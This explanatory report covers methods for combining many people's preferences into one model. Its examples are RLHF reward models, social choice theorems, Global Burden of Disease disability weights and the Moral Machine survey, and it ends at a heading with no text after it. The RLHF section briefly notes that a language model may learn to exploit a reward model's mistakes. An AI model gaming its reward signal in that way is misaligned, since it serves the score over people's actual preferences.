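# Aggregating Diverse Human Preferences into a Global Preference Model: Methods, Group Weights and Unequal Information

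## What it takes to turn many people's preferences into one model

A global preference model is a single score, ranking or distribution meant to represent the preferences of people across many countries and social groups. Researchers have built such models from surveys about the severity of illnesses and about what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash. Companies that train language models build them from people's choices between a chatbot's answers. In each case, the developers collect judgements from a sample of people, give each group some weight, and apply a rule to combine the judgements.

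A preference model is a function, fitted to people's choices, that predicts which of two options they prefer or how many people prefer each. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective result. The study of such rules goes back to Borda and Condorcet in the 1780s. Its modern form, social choice theory, includes two theorems that are relevant to every attempt to build a global model.

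### Kinds of preference data

The simplest way to collect preferences is to show a person two options and ask which one she prefers. These pairwise choices are easy to interpret, but they don't record how strongly she prefers one option to the other. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that their usefulness also depends heavily on which items the researcher pairs. Suppose a consistent person puts A above B, and C above D. If she then puts B above C, her three answers settle the order of all four options. If the third question is about A and D instead, and she picks A, several orders remain possible.

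A ranking puts three or more options in order, which amounts to choosing between every pair of them. Like pairwise choices, it doesn't show how strong each preference is. Someone who puts C first because the other options would ruin her can submit the same ranking as someone who puts C first on a whim.

In a rating task, people grade each option separately, for example from 1 to 5. These scores are an imperfect measure of strength of feeling because people use scales differently, and a 4 from a generous rater may mean less than a 3 from a severe one. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared ratings with pairwise choices by having the same five experts judge the same paintings both ways, 50 at a time. The pairwise choices produced more agreement between experts, or more stable rankings, on all four measures. The gap tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception.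 But the pairwise rankings came in arbitrary units, so they did not allow comparisons between paintings in different categories. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) suggests collecting both, and describes a simple setting in which splitting a fixed budget between ratings and comparisons gives more accurate results than spending it all on either one.

Willingness to pay expresses everyone's preferences in a common unit, but a dollar matters less to people who have more money. Suppose two people would each give up 1% of a month's income to have a clinic nearby. One earns $2,000 a month and reports $20, while the other earns $20,000 and reports $200. Adding these amounts counts the richer person's preference ten times as much, although both offered the same share of their income. Measuring preferences in money therefore implicitly weights groups by income.

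Any of these answers may also be a poor guide to what the person wants. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the example of a smart pantry that logs what its owner eats. The owner eats Doritos out of habit whenever they are available, but would rather eat something healthier.

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

Pairwise choices are the standard input for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three stages. First, developers train a text-prediction model further on good answers written by people. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the developers fit a reward model to their choices. A reward model is a preference model that scores a language model's answers during training. It is often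 a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model towards answers with high scores. A penalty keeps it close to its starting point, because otherwise it may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

RLHF is now only one part of this kind of training, alongside instruction training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers still use it for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

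To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two options' scores into the probability that a person chooses one over the other. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of answers a and b, then

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the model predicts that a wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible.

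The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73 per cent, so pairwise data can identify differences between scores but not their absolute levels, as Liu and colleagues explain.

The formula also doesn't show where the other 27 choices come from. They could come from one person who wavers, or from a population in which 73 people firmly want a and 27 firmly want b. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends reading the formula as a local approximation to a complicated process. On this view, the formula is useful because it is simple to fit, but it does not capture every source of variation in preferences.

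A single label also leaves out the reasons for a person's choice. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. She may have known the right name, or she may have liked the caution or the extra length. Researchers use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's answer but isn't given to the preference model, and this often includes what the person knows.

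### One score or a distribution

A model that gives each option one score has to reduce every disagreement to a difference between scores. If 55 per cent of people choose A over B and the rest choose B, a Bradley-Terry model of that one comparison scores A 0.20 higher than B. The preference of the other 45 per cent shows only in how narrow that gap is.

The alternative is to predict the shares themselves. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, call this distributional pluralism and distinguish it from the search for one broadly acceptable answer. Which is better depends on the use. A ministry with one budget must eventually act on a single result, but a user who asks a chatbot about a public controversy wants to know how opinion is divided, which a single score would leave out.

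A distribution still needs group weights. Wu and Bodhwani write the population's distribution as a weighted mix, in which each group's distribution counts in proportion to the group's share of the population:

P(answer) = w₁ × P(answer in group 1) + w₂ × P(answer in group 2) + …

A model can match this mix and still be wrong about every group in it. In their invented example, one group chooses option A 80 per cent of the time, and another group of equal size chooses it 20 per cent of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still correctly predicts that people choose option A 50 per cent of the time overall.

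### A population of three groups

This invented example shows how much the result depends on the method of combining preferences. It has three groups and three options, and everyone within a group has the same preferences. The numbers are utilities, which measure how much a member of the group wants each option.

| Group | Share of population | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 55% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
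| Group 2 | 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Group 3 | 15% | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Average utility | | 1.10 | 1.60 | 2.10 |

In pairwise majority votes, A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, because Group 1 is more than half the population. B beats C by 85 to 15, so the majority order is A, B, C.

Average utility ranks the options in the opposite order. Option C gets 0.55 × 0 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 10 = 2.10, while B gets 1.60 and A gets 1.10. Both methods use the same preferences, but the vote doesn't measure how strongly Group 3 wants C. In the average, that strength outweighs the mild preference of a much larger group.

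So the aggregation rule alone can decide the winner, and so can the group weights. A wins its votes only while Group 1 holds more than half the weight. If a survey reaches too few Group 1 members and they make up only 45 per cent of the sample, B beats A by 55 to 45 unless the researchers correct this with survey weights. What respondents know matters just as much. Suppose a tenth of Group 1 prefer A to B only because they have not heard about a drawback of A. Once they hear of it, A's support against B drops to 49.5 per cent and B wins every vote, with the rule and the weights unchanged.

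An election has a list of voters and a law that fixes how to count their votes. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) describe how a reward model differs. Each evaluator sees a small part of an endless supply of possible answers, the evaluators may not represent the population, and the finished model has to score answers that none of them saw. They split the problem into generalising from judged answers to new ones and deciding how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. They argue that RLHF research has worked almost exclusively on generalising. If nobody works on how to combine preferences, the training procedure still combines them, using whatever rule and weights it happens to contain.

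### Arrow's theorem

A well-known defect of majority voting is that it can fail to produce a winner. If three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, so no option comes out on top. This doesn't happen with the population in the table because one group has an outright majority.

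In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule based only on people's rankings can meet five conditions at once. The conditions are that the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings, always returns a collective ranking, follows every unanimous preference, orders any two options solely by how people order those two, and has no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail. Any rule for combining preferences must therefore give up at least one of these conditions or use information beyond rankings.

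Practical rules give something up. The Borda count, for example, scores an option by how often it beats the others, and it drops the condition about pairs. The other way out is to use more than rankings, as the averages in the table do. Arrow rejected this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's when nothing settles how much stronger one person's preference must be to offset someone else's opposite preference.

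### Harsanyi's theorem and the size of a unit

*Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) gives the main argument for adding utilities, which starts from how people choose between gambles. Suppose a member of Group 3 finds B for certain as good as a 10 per cent chance of C and a 90 per cent chance of A. This shows how far B is from A and C on that person's scale, which a ranking leaves out. If A has utility 0 and C has utility 10, B must have utility 1. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, yields such a scale for anyone whose choices between gambles are consistent.

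Harsanyi's theorem has three premises: each person's preferences between gambles obey expected utility theory, so do the collective preferences, and the collective preferences follow the individuals whenever they all agree. It then follows that collective utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities,

W = β₁U₁ + β₂U₂ + … + βₙUₙ,

give or take a constant. The premises take for granted that everyone attaches the same probabilities to events, and the result is in difficulty when beliefs differ.

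The theorem supports a weighted sum but does not determine the weights. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, set out the conditions that restrict them. If the collective must be indifferent whenever everyone is, but need not follow people otherwise, some weights may be zero or even negative. A stronger unanimity condition makes every weight positive. Equal weights also require anonymity, meaning that the result stays the same when people swap utility levels. Anonymity is a substantive moral demand, and it presupposes a common unit of utility.

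Choices between gambles cannot provide a common unit for different people's preferences, because each person's scale comes from that person's choices alone, and its zero and unit are as arbitrary as those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. For this reason, Greaves accepts in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Harsanyi established at most a weighted version of utilitarianism.

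The ranking in the table depends on how each group's numbers are scaled. If all of Group 3's numbers are multiplied by 0.6, so that A, B and C are worth 0, 0.6 and 6, its members would still make exactly the same choices, including between gambles. But the averages become 1.10 for A, 1.54 for B and 1.50 for C, so B overtakes C. Rescaling every group's numbers to run from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best looks even-handed, but the averages are then 0.55 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.35 for C, and C, first in the original table, comes last.

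C's win with 2.10 thus depends on the assumption that one unit of utility is the same size in all three groups. On that assumption, a member of Group 3 who gets C instead of A gains five times what a member of Group 1 loses. Neither votes nor gambles could confirm this assumption. Shrinking Group 3's unit to 0.6 has the same effect as giving the group a weight of 0.6, so an argument about units is also an argument about group weights.

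The zero points don't affect the ranking here, because adding 5 to all of Group 1's numbers raises the three averages equally. In a later essay, *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) makes the general point that a sum or an average requires comparing differences in utility between people, whereas maximin, which picks the option whose worst-off group does best, requires comparing levels.

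People have long disputed whether anyone can make such comparisons, and many economists reject them. Ng argues in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that questions about equality and distribution require them, and defends them using the economist Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. A separate dispute is whether utilities derived from gambles measure well-being, even for one person. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark held that Harsanyi had given no reason to think they do. Greaves regards this as largely a dispute about words, because "well-being" probably had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory provided one.

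Harsanyi thought the difficulties of comparing different people's utilities were exaggerated for the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life. For example, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert compares utilities when trying to work out which friend would enjoy it most. But he expected significant errors when people judge others whose cultural and social background is very different from their own, as is normal for a model that covers many countries. He wrote in his 1955 paper that the amount of factual information available about the individuals also determines whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgements.

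## Disability weights from surveys on several continents

Since the 1990s, researchers on the Global Burden of Disease study have rated the severity of illnesses and injuries on a single scale and applied the same ratings in every country. Each rating, called a disability weight, lies between 0, for full health, and 1, for a loss of health as great as death. To find the burden of a condition in disability-adjusted life-years, or DALYs, researchers multiply its weight by the number of people living with it and add the years of life lost to early deaths. With a weight of 0.05, twenty years lived with a condition count as much as one year lost to early death.

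The disability weights are a global preference model. They use some people's judgements of how bad deafness is to set how much it counts for everyone, including when a government chooses whether to treat deafness or something else.

### Ten experts and the person trade-off

The 1996 disability weights came from a panel of ten health experts who valued 483 health states, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, a June 2026 article, adds that the panel's members were mostly from high-income countries, and that they judged 22 conditions directly and placed the rest by analogy.

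For the direct judgements, the experts used the person trade-off, which finds how many people one health programme must help to be as valuable as another. In the first of its two versions, an expert compared an extra year of life for 1,000 healthy people with an extra year for a larger number of people who had a condition such as blindness. If she found the two programmes equally good when the second reached 2,500 blind people, a year lived with blindness counted as 1,000/2,500, or 0.4, of a healthy year, so the weight was 0.6. In the second version, she compared the extra year for 1,000 healthy people with curing some number of blind people for a year. To be consistent with a weight of 0.6, her answer should be 1,000/0.6, or about 1,667.

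The organisers required the two answers to agree. Arnesen and Nord (1999), in *The value of DALY life*, objected that this forced people to give answers that violated their ethical beliefs. Someone who thinks a blind person's life is as worth extending as anyone else's will answer 1,000 to the first question, which gives blindness a weight of 0. But a weight of 0 implies that curing blindness does no good. To make her two answers agree, she has to put a lower value on extending blind people's lives.

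Marie-Louise Essink-Bot and colleagues, who coordinated a European project on disability weights, replied that a weight describes the severity of a condition, not the worth of a disabled person's life. They argued that without such weights, preventing or curing a disability would appear to bring no benefit. But they accepted that the two questions were different and need not produce the same value, although the 1996 procedure depended on their doing so. Arnesen and Nord wrote that Christopher Murray, who led the study, and his colleagues had eventually come to see the questions as a mistake too.

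### Asking the public who is healthier

For the 2010 edition of the study, Salomon, Vos and colleagues asked members of the public instead of experts (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, 2012). They surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 through an open website. Respondents considered short descriptions of two imaginary people with different health problems and said which person was healthier. A computer chose each pair at random, and each person in the household surveys judged 15 pairs. People with no schooling could answer these questions, and respondents did not have to decide whose life to extend.

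To turn 379,492 of these choices into scores, the researchers used probit regression. It works like the Bradley-Terry model but with a normal curve:

P(a judged healthier than b) = Φ(s(a) − s(b)),

where s(a) and s(b) are the two conditions' scores and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If 69 per cent of respondents call a healthier, a scores 0.5 higher, and if 84 per cent do, the gap is 1.

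Like the Bradley-Terry model, the regression treats hesitation and firm disagreement the same way, so two conditions that different countries rank in opposite orders can be estimated as equally severe.

Probit scores show how far apart conditions are, but not how any of them compares with death. To make that comparison, one of the four versions of the web survey included population health equivalence questions about 30 conditions. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) describes these questions, which compare two health programmes. One prevents 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly. The other prevents between 1,500 and 10,000 people from getting a lifelong illness that doesn't kill. Respondents say which programme does more for the population's health. If the two seem equally good when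 the second protects 5,000 people, the lifelong illness has a weight of 1,000/5,000, or 0.2.

Salomon and colleagues then transformed each of these weights w into ln(w / (1 − w)) and fitted a straight line relating the transformed weights to the probit scores. They used the line to convert the scores of all 220 conditions into weights. Acute schizophrenia had the highest weight, at 0.76, while mild anaemia had a weight of 0.005.

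Only web respondents answered the equivalence questions, so the answers of people interviewed in Bangladesh and Tanzania affected how conditions compare with one another but not how disability compares with death.

Haagsma and colleagues asked the general public in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden the same questions. Raising the number of people a programme helped from 1,500 to 10,000 should have changed many answers. It raised the share who chose that programme by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 points among the most educated, as one would expect if many people were answering at random. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, therefore added the Europeans' paired comparisons to the pool but still used the earlier web survey to set the trade-off between disability and death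 for every country. The respondents to that survey were volunteers who were unusually educated and interested in health.

### Which respondents dominate the pool

The 2010 surveys reached very different people. The last column of this table gives the correlation between each survey's scores and the scores from all the surveys combined.

| Survey | Respondents | With higher education | Correlation with pooled scores |
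|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh (one rural subdistrict) | 2,610 | 4% | 0.75 |
| Indonesia (three provinces) | 2,430 | 35% | 0.9 or higher |
| Peru (metropolitan Lima) | 2,926 | 41% | 0.9 or higher |
| Tanzania (Pemba Island) | 2,613 | 1% | 0.9 or higher |
| United States (telephone) | 3,323 | 62% | 0.9 or higher |
| Open web survey | 16,328 | 93% | 0.9 or higher |

The published methods mention no adjustment for population, such as post-stratification, which weights each group's answers by its population share divided by its sample share. A survey's influence therefore depends on how many comparisons it supplies. The web survey had 54 per cent of the respondents, 44 per cent of whom lived in the United States. With the telephone survey included, Americans made up 35 per cent of the sample, although they are less than 5 per cent of the world's population.

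The four household surveys outside the United States arguably had the best samples, since interviewers visited randomly chosen homes and 93 per cent of the people they selected took part. These surveys supplied 35 per cent of the respondents and covered only 108 of the 220 conditions, because the researchers wanted descriptions of no more than 35 words and problems that could plausibly last a lifetime. Only web respondents judged the other 112.

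Internet access and education both limited who answered the web survey. The team recruited respondents through scientific journals and meetings, social media and its own professional contacts. The survey was in English at first and later in Spanish and Mandarin. It drew people from 167 countries, but few from Africa or the Middle East.

The European surveys added 30,660 respondents, bringing the pool to 60,890, with slightly over half from the four European countries. The share from Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania fell from 35 to 17 per cent. The European samples matched their countries' populations by age, sex and education, but they came from internet panels and left out everyone over 65. It is unclear how educated these respondents were, because Haagsma and colleagues put 25 per cent of them in the highest education category, while Salomon and colleagues put 60 per cent there.

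Of the 235 health states in the 2013 edition, 48 had new or reworded descriptions that appeared only in the European surveys. Complete deafness was one of them, so the weight that a health ministry in Tanzania uses for it is based on comparisons made by Hungarian, Italian, Dutch and Swedish respondents.

### High correlations and large differences

Salomon and colleagues took the correlations as strong evidence of common values, contrary to the widespread view that people in different cultures rate disability very differently. The IHME, the University of Washington institute that coordinates the study, described the result as a nearly universal construct of human health.

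The best evidence for this is the comparison between Pemba Island and the web survey. About a third of the Pemba respondents had never been to school and nearly all the web respondents had higher education, yet the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.89. This is a harder test than comparing each survey with the pool, because the pool includes that survey's own answers.

Even so, a high correlation is fairly easy to get when the conditions range from trivial to devastating, because almost everyone agrees about pairs that are far apart in severity. It can hide large disagreements about particular conditions. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries* (Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 37,318 people in Japan and also found a high correlation with the global weights. But for 55 of the 226 conditions compared, the Japanese and global weights differed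 by more than a factor of two, which changes the estimated years lived with that disability by the same factor.

Correlations between the paired comparisons also can't show disagreement about how bad disability is compared with death. Suppose people in one country considered disability much worse relative to death, so that w / (1 − w) doubled for every condition. Weights of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.70 would become 0.10, 0.33 and 0.82. These people could still give the same answers about who is healthier, which would make the correlation 1. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether countries make similar trade-offs between fatal and non-fatal conditions.

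The Bangladeshi results are hard to interpret. Their correlation with the pooled scores is 0.75, so the pooled scores account for only 56 per cent of the variation in the Bangladeshi scores. The Bangladeshi answers were also the noisiest, so the difference could reflect confusion about the task rather than a different view of illness. Lack of schooling can't be the whole explanation, since respondents on Pemba Island had similarly little schooling.

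Some studies in poorer communities found much less agreement. *Disability Weights Estimates From India in 2018* reports on interviews with 2,055 people in the states of Odisha and Telangana, whose weights had a rank correlation of 0.104 with the global ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the interviewers used pictures, a rating scale and card sorting instead of paired comparisons, and covered only 14 conditions. The two states are easier to compare with each other because the method was the same in both. Respondents in both rated breast cancer the most severe condition, but the mildest was a broken arm in Odisha and diarrhoea in Telangana. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* covers a poor community in Cape Town. The local weights there also differed significantly from the global set, according to *Escaping the metric-driven governance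 trap in global health*.

A larger sample doesn't necessarily settle such questions. A Chinese team collected answers from 468,541 people using the Global Burden of Disease method. In *Letter to the editor*, Hampton, Haigh and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the resulting weights rated complete hearing loss as less severe than profound hearing loss, and tuberculosis as less severe for people who also had HIV. It would be odd to call either result a cultural difference without first checking how respondents understood the descriptions.

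The European surveys look more reassuring. Each country's scores correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the four-country pool, and for 141 of 172 conditions the European weight fell within the uncertainty interval of the 2010 weight. But many of those intervals are wide. The one for a recently broken pelvis ran from 0.257 to 0.545, and the European weight of 0.205 still fell below it. Haagsma and colleagues also used the 2010 weights to convert their scores, because their own equivalence questions had failed, and this kept the two sets at a similar overall level. They caution that the comparison covers only how conditions rank against each other.

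In 2015 Salomon and colleagues responded to the doubts about their samples by showing that the weights changed little when they added the European respondents. For conditions whose descriptions had not changed, the old and new weights had a correlation of 0.992, and 80 per cent of the weights changed by less than a fifth. But roughly half the data was the same in both calculations, so the two sets were bound to be similar. The researchers accept that some weights changed substantially and that most respondents now live in rich countries, and they call for more data from other settings.

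An earlier study of 241 informants in 14 countries found differences large enough to cast doubt on any universal set of disability weights. Salomon and colleagues suggest that its small, hand-picked samples may have exaggerated these differences. They also suggest that their own question may have produced more agreement because it was about health rather than welfare. The same injury can do far more damage to someone's life in a country without disability insurance, even though the loss of health is the same.

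This explanation is plausible, but it limits what the agreement means. The weight for blindness fell from 0.60 in the old study to about 0.20, and the weight for infertility fell from 0.18 to 0.01. Salomon and colleagues think the change of question may partly explain the drop for blindness. *Estimating the effectiveness of a hospital's interventions in India* compares the old and new weights, and by its figures a year of restored sight for a cataract patient counts for about a third of what it did before. People in many countries may agree that a blind person is fairly healthy and still disagree about how bad it is to be blind, and the second judgement may matter more to a government choosing between health programmes.

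### What respondents knew

Most respondents had never lived with the conditions they were judging and had to rely on a few lines of plain language that usually left out the name of the disease. The 2010 description of complete hearing loss did not mention difficulty in relating to other people, and respondents gave the condition a weight of 0.033. After the researchers added social isolation and communication problems to the description, the weight rose to 0.215. For a million people with complete hearing loss, this raises the estimate from 33,000 to 215,000 years lived with disability each year. Adding incontinence to the description of a treated spinal cord injury below the neck raised its weight from 0.047 to 0.296.

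Only Europeans judged the new descriptions, so the change of respondents could explain part of the increase, but probably not much of it. Among conditions with unchanged descriptions, the biggest shift after the Europeans joined was 0.13, while the weight for deafness rose by 0.18 and the weight for the spinal injury by 0.25. Salomon and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than differences between countries. This weakens the case against a universal set of weights, but it also means whoever writes the descriptions has more influence on some weights than any national group of respondents.

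Short descriptions can make countries appear to agree more or less than they do. If a description omits something that people in different places would judge differently, their answers will look more alike than they should. But respondents may also fill in missing details from their local experience. Someone who lives where wheelchairs are scarce may imagine a different life for the same injured person, and the regression cannot account for this hidden context.

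Extra information can distort answers too. The researchers avoided naming causes in other descriptions, but the descriptions of drug use disorders named drug use as the cause. These conditions received much higher weights than in earlier studies, and Salomon and colleagues suspect that some respondents were expressing moral disapproval. Europeans gave profound intellectual disability a lower weight than back pain, and Haagsma and colleagues say one possible explanation is that respondents did not think of the disability as an illness.

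Asking people who have the conditions would produce comparisons based on unequal information, because each person knows what daily life is like with their own condition but not with the others. Many also adapt to a long illness, and Salomon and colleagues worry that their answers would understate the loss of health. But a person who rates her life highly after ten years in a wheelchair may have lowered her expectations, or she may have learned that it is less bad than outsiders imagine. The deafness result shows that outsiders can also underestimate how bad a condition is, because they overlook a serious part of it until someone points it out.

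Health professionals were consulted in the 1990s because they had seen many conditions. But when they rate a condition, they may also picture the illnesses that usually accompany it and rate them all together. The argument for asking the public is mainly democratic, since the weights guide public spending. That argument would be stronger if respondents gave informed preferences, meaning what they would prefer after learning the relevant facts, but a 35-word description can convey only a few facts.

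Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, built weights for injuries from a standard health questionnaire completed by 29,770 injured people. These patients described their own health, so nobody had to imagine the injury from a summary. However, the cohort covered only Australia, New Zealand, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands.

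### The weights in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study covers 375 diseases and injuries and still multiplies the number of people with each condition by a disability weight. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* reports that the weights in recent editions are based on the judgements of over 60,000 members of the public, which matches the 2015 pool. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, an overview from October 2026, also says that the study moved away from the person trade-off with the changes made for its 2010 edition.

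*Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* calls the use of public surveys an advance but argues that the weights still differ substantially from preferences in poor communities.

Several countries and regions have produced their own weights. He, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Can global or national disability weights represent provincial level?*, set out to find weights for the Chinese province of Anhui because few Asians had taken part in the global surveys. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, surveyed 3,994 Dutch people. Local weights make sense when a government is setting priorities at home, but they are less useful for comparing countries, because a difference in burden could come from the weights as well as from the amount of disease.

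Researchers often borrow whichever set of weights is available. *A systematic review of the methodological considerations in Campylobacter burden of disease* (2025) covers 23 studies of Campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning. Of these studies, 39 per cent used the global weights, and others used Dutch or European ones. A national study in Japan, published six years before the large Japanese survey, used the European weights to measure the severity of the infection in Japanese patients.

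## Models of individual people that vote, from the Moral Machine to a food charity

The disability weights came from merging everyone's answers into one set of scores. Another method is to fit a separate preference model to each person and have the models vote on each new decision. In principle, this preserves people's disagreements until the vote. Researchers have tried it with 1.3 million visitors to a website about self-driving cars and with about two dozen people connected with a food charity in Pittsburgh.

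### The Moral Machine's dilemmas

The Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016, shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions, made in ten languages by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

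Each group has between one and five members, drawn from 20 characters that include a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. A session has 13 dilemmas. Age, gender, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives get two each, and the last is completely random. The age dilemmas, for example, put younger characters on one side and older ones on the other. In every dilemma the software also varies whether the car has to swerve to save a group, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. There are about 26 million possible combinations.

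With so many combinations, the researchers didn't try to estimate a preference for each dilemma. They estimated an average effect for each attribute. For age, the formula is

effect = P(younger group spared) − P(older group spared),

averaged over everything else that varied. The result was 0.49. One of the two groups always dies, so the probabilities add up to 1, and an effect of 0.49 means that people spared the younger group about 75 per cent of the time. The effect for staying on course was only 0.06, which is a split of 53 to 47. Because the software assigned the other attributes at random, they should not distort these comparisons. Dilemmas without crossing signals came up more often than the rest, and the researchers corrected for this by weighting.

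The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The random dilemmas also allowed comparisons between single characters. The probability of sparing a girl was 0.15 higher than that of sparing an adult man or woman, while the probability for a cat was 0.16 lower. Respondents were also less likely to spare a criminal than a dog.

Some of these results conflict with existing ethical guidance. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving proposed rules prohibiting any distinction based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers have to follow public opinion on this, but they warn of a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children.

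### Three clusters of countries

For each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the researchers calculated all nine effects, measured how far each effect was from the average across countries, and grouped countries with similar profiles. This produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

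The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing high-status characters were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a much weaker preference for humans over pets, and unusually strong preferences for women and for fit characters. People in all three clusters gave similar weight to sparing pedestrians over passengers and law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers. The differences between clusters are of degree. For example, people in Eastern countries still tended to spare the young, but by a smaller margin.

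The clusters partly match other research on culture. Awad and colleagues divided the countries into nine finer clusters and compared them with the nine cultural groups on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries according to surveys about values. When each cluster takes the label of its most common cultural group, 59 per cent of countries get the correct label, far more than in any of 1,000 random groupings. Language doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because almost the same clusters appeared when the researchers kept only decisions that people had made from the pictures, without opening the written description.

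National institutions also predicted people's choices to some extent. Respondents were harsher on jaywalkers in countries with a stronger rule of law. For each standard deviation increase in the World Bank's rule-of-law indicator, the preference for sparing the law-abiding rose by 3.4 percentage points. The correlation was 0.30, which leaves most of the variation between countries unexplained. The researchers suggest that people in countries with weak institutions are used to seeing rules broken without punishment.

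In countries with greater income inequality, respondents favoured high-status characters more. One possible reason is that daily experience of inequality affects people's moral views. Another, mentioned in the article's supplement, is that high-status people were overrepresented among the respondents, particularly in unequal countries. If so, part of the correlation reflects who visited the website, and a preference model built from these answers would favour the rich partly because they gave a disproportionate share of the answers. The researchers raise the possibility of cars that protect their wealthy owners at other people's expense.

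### Who played, and how much each country counts

Respondents chose to take part after finding the site, often through social media or the press, and played for as long as they liked. About 70 per cent were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to university. Awad and colleagues argue that such people resemble the likely first buyers of self-driving cars. That is a reasonable argument about customers, but it leaves out pedestrians who will never own a self-driving car and could be killed by one.

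The researchers checked for self-selection in several ways. Among the 492,921 people who completed an optional survey, they compared men with women, rich with poor, religious with non-religious, and other groups. Some effects differed in size. For example, the preference for sparing women was 0.06 weaker among men. But no effect changed direction between groups, so a different mix of the same kinds of people would not have reversed any of the nine preferences.

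They also applied post-stratification to the American respondents, using census data and 300 cells defined by age, sex, income and education. Twenty cells had no respondents, but these covered less than 4 per cent of the population. After weighting, only the preference for sparing pedestrians changed much. This is good evidence that the strong American preferences don't come from having too many young men in the sample. Weighting can't show whether a 60-year-old woman who plays an online game about car crashes thinks like other women her age. The researchers did not repeat the exercise for the other 129 countries.

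The country weights are a bigger problem for a global model. National samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people. The largest sample gets about a fifth of the total weight if every respondent counts equally, but 1/130 if every country does. Equal country weights also make one person in the smallest sample count as much as 4,437 people in the largest.

Suppose the three groups from the first section are countries, and the number of respondents from each is proportional to its population. If every respondent counts equally, A wins as before. If every country counts equally, B beats both A and C by two countries to one, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

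Equal country weights also make the result noisier, because small samples count as much as large ones. If a country has 101 respondents who each finish one session, they judge about 200 age dilemmas in total. The country's estimated age effect is then uncertain by around 0.12 in either direction, which is large compared with the differences between many countries.

Awad and colleagues discuss a third choice, weighting each country by its population, which would shift influence towards China and India. They consider all three choices defensible but open to criticism. Their main results use unweighted answers, so the countries with the most visitors had the most influence. This matters more for how a car should trade one preference off against another than for the direction of the strongest preferences, which is the same nearly everywhere.

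### From 1.3 million models to one

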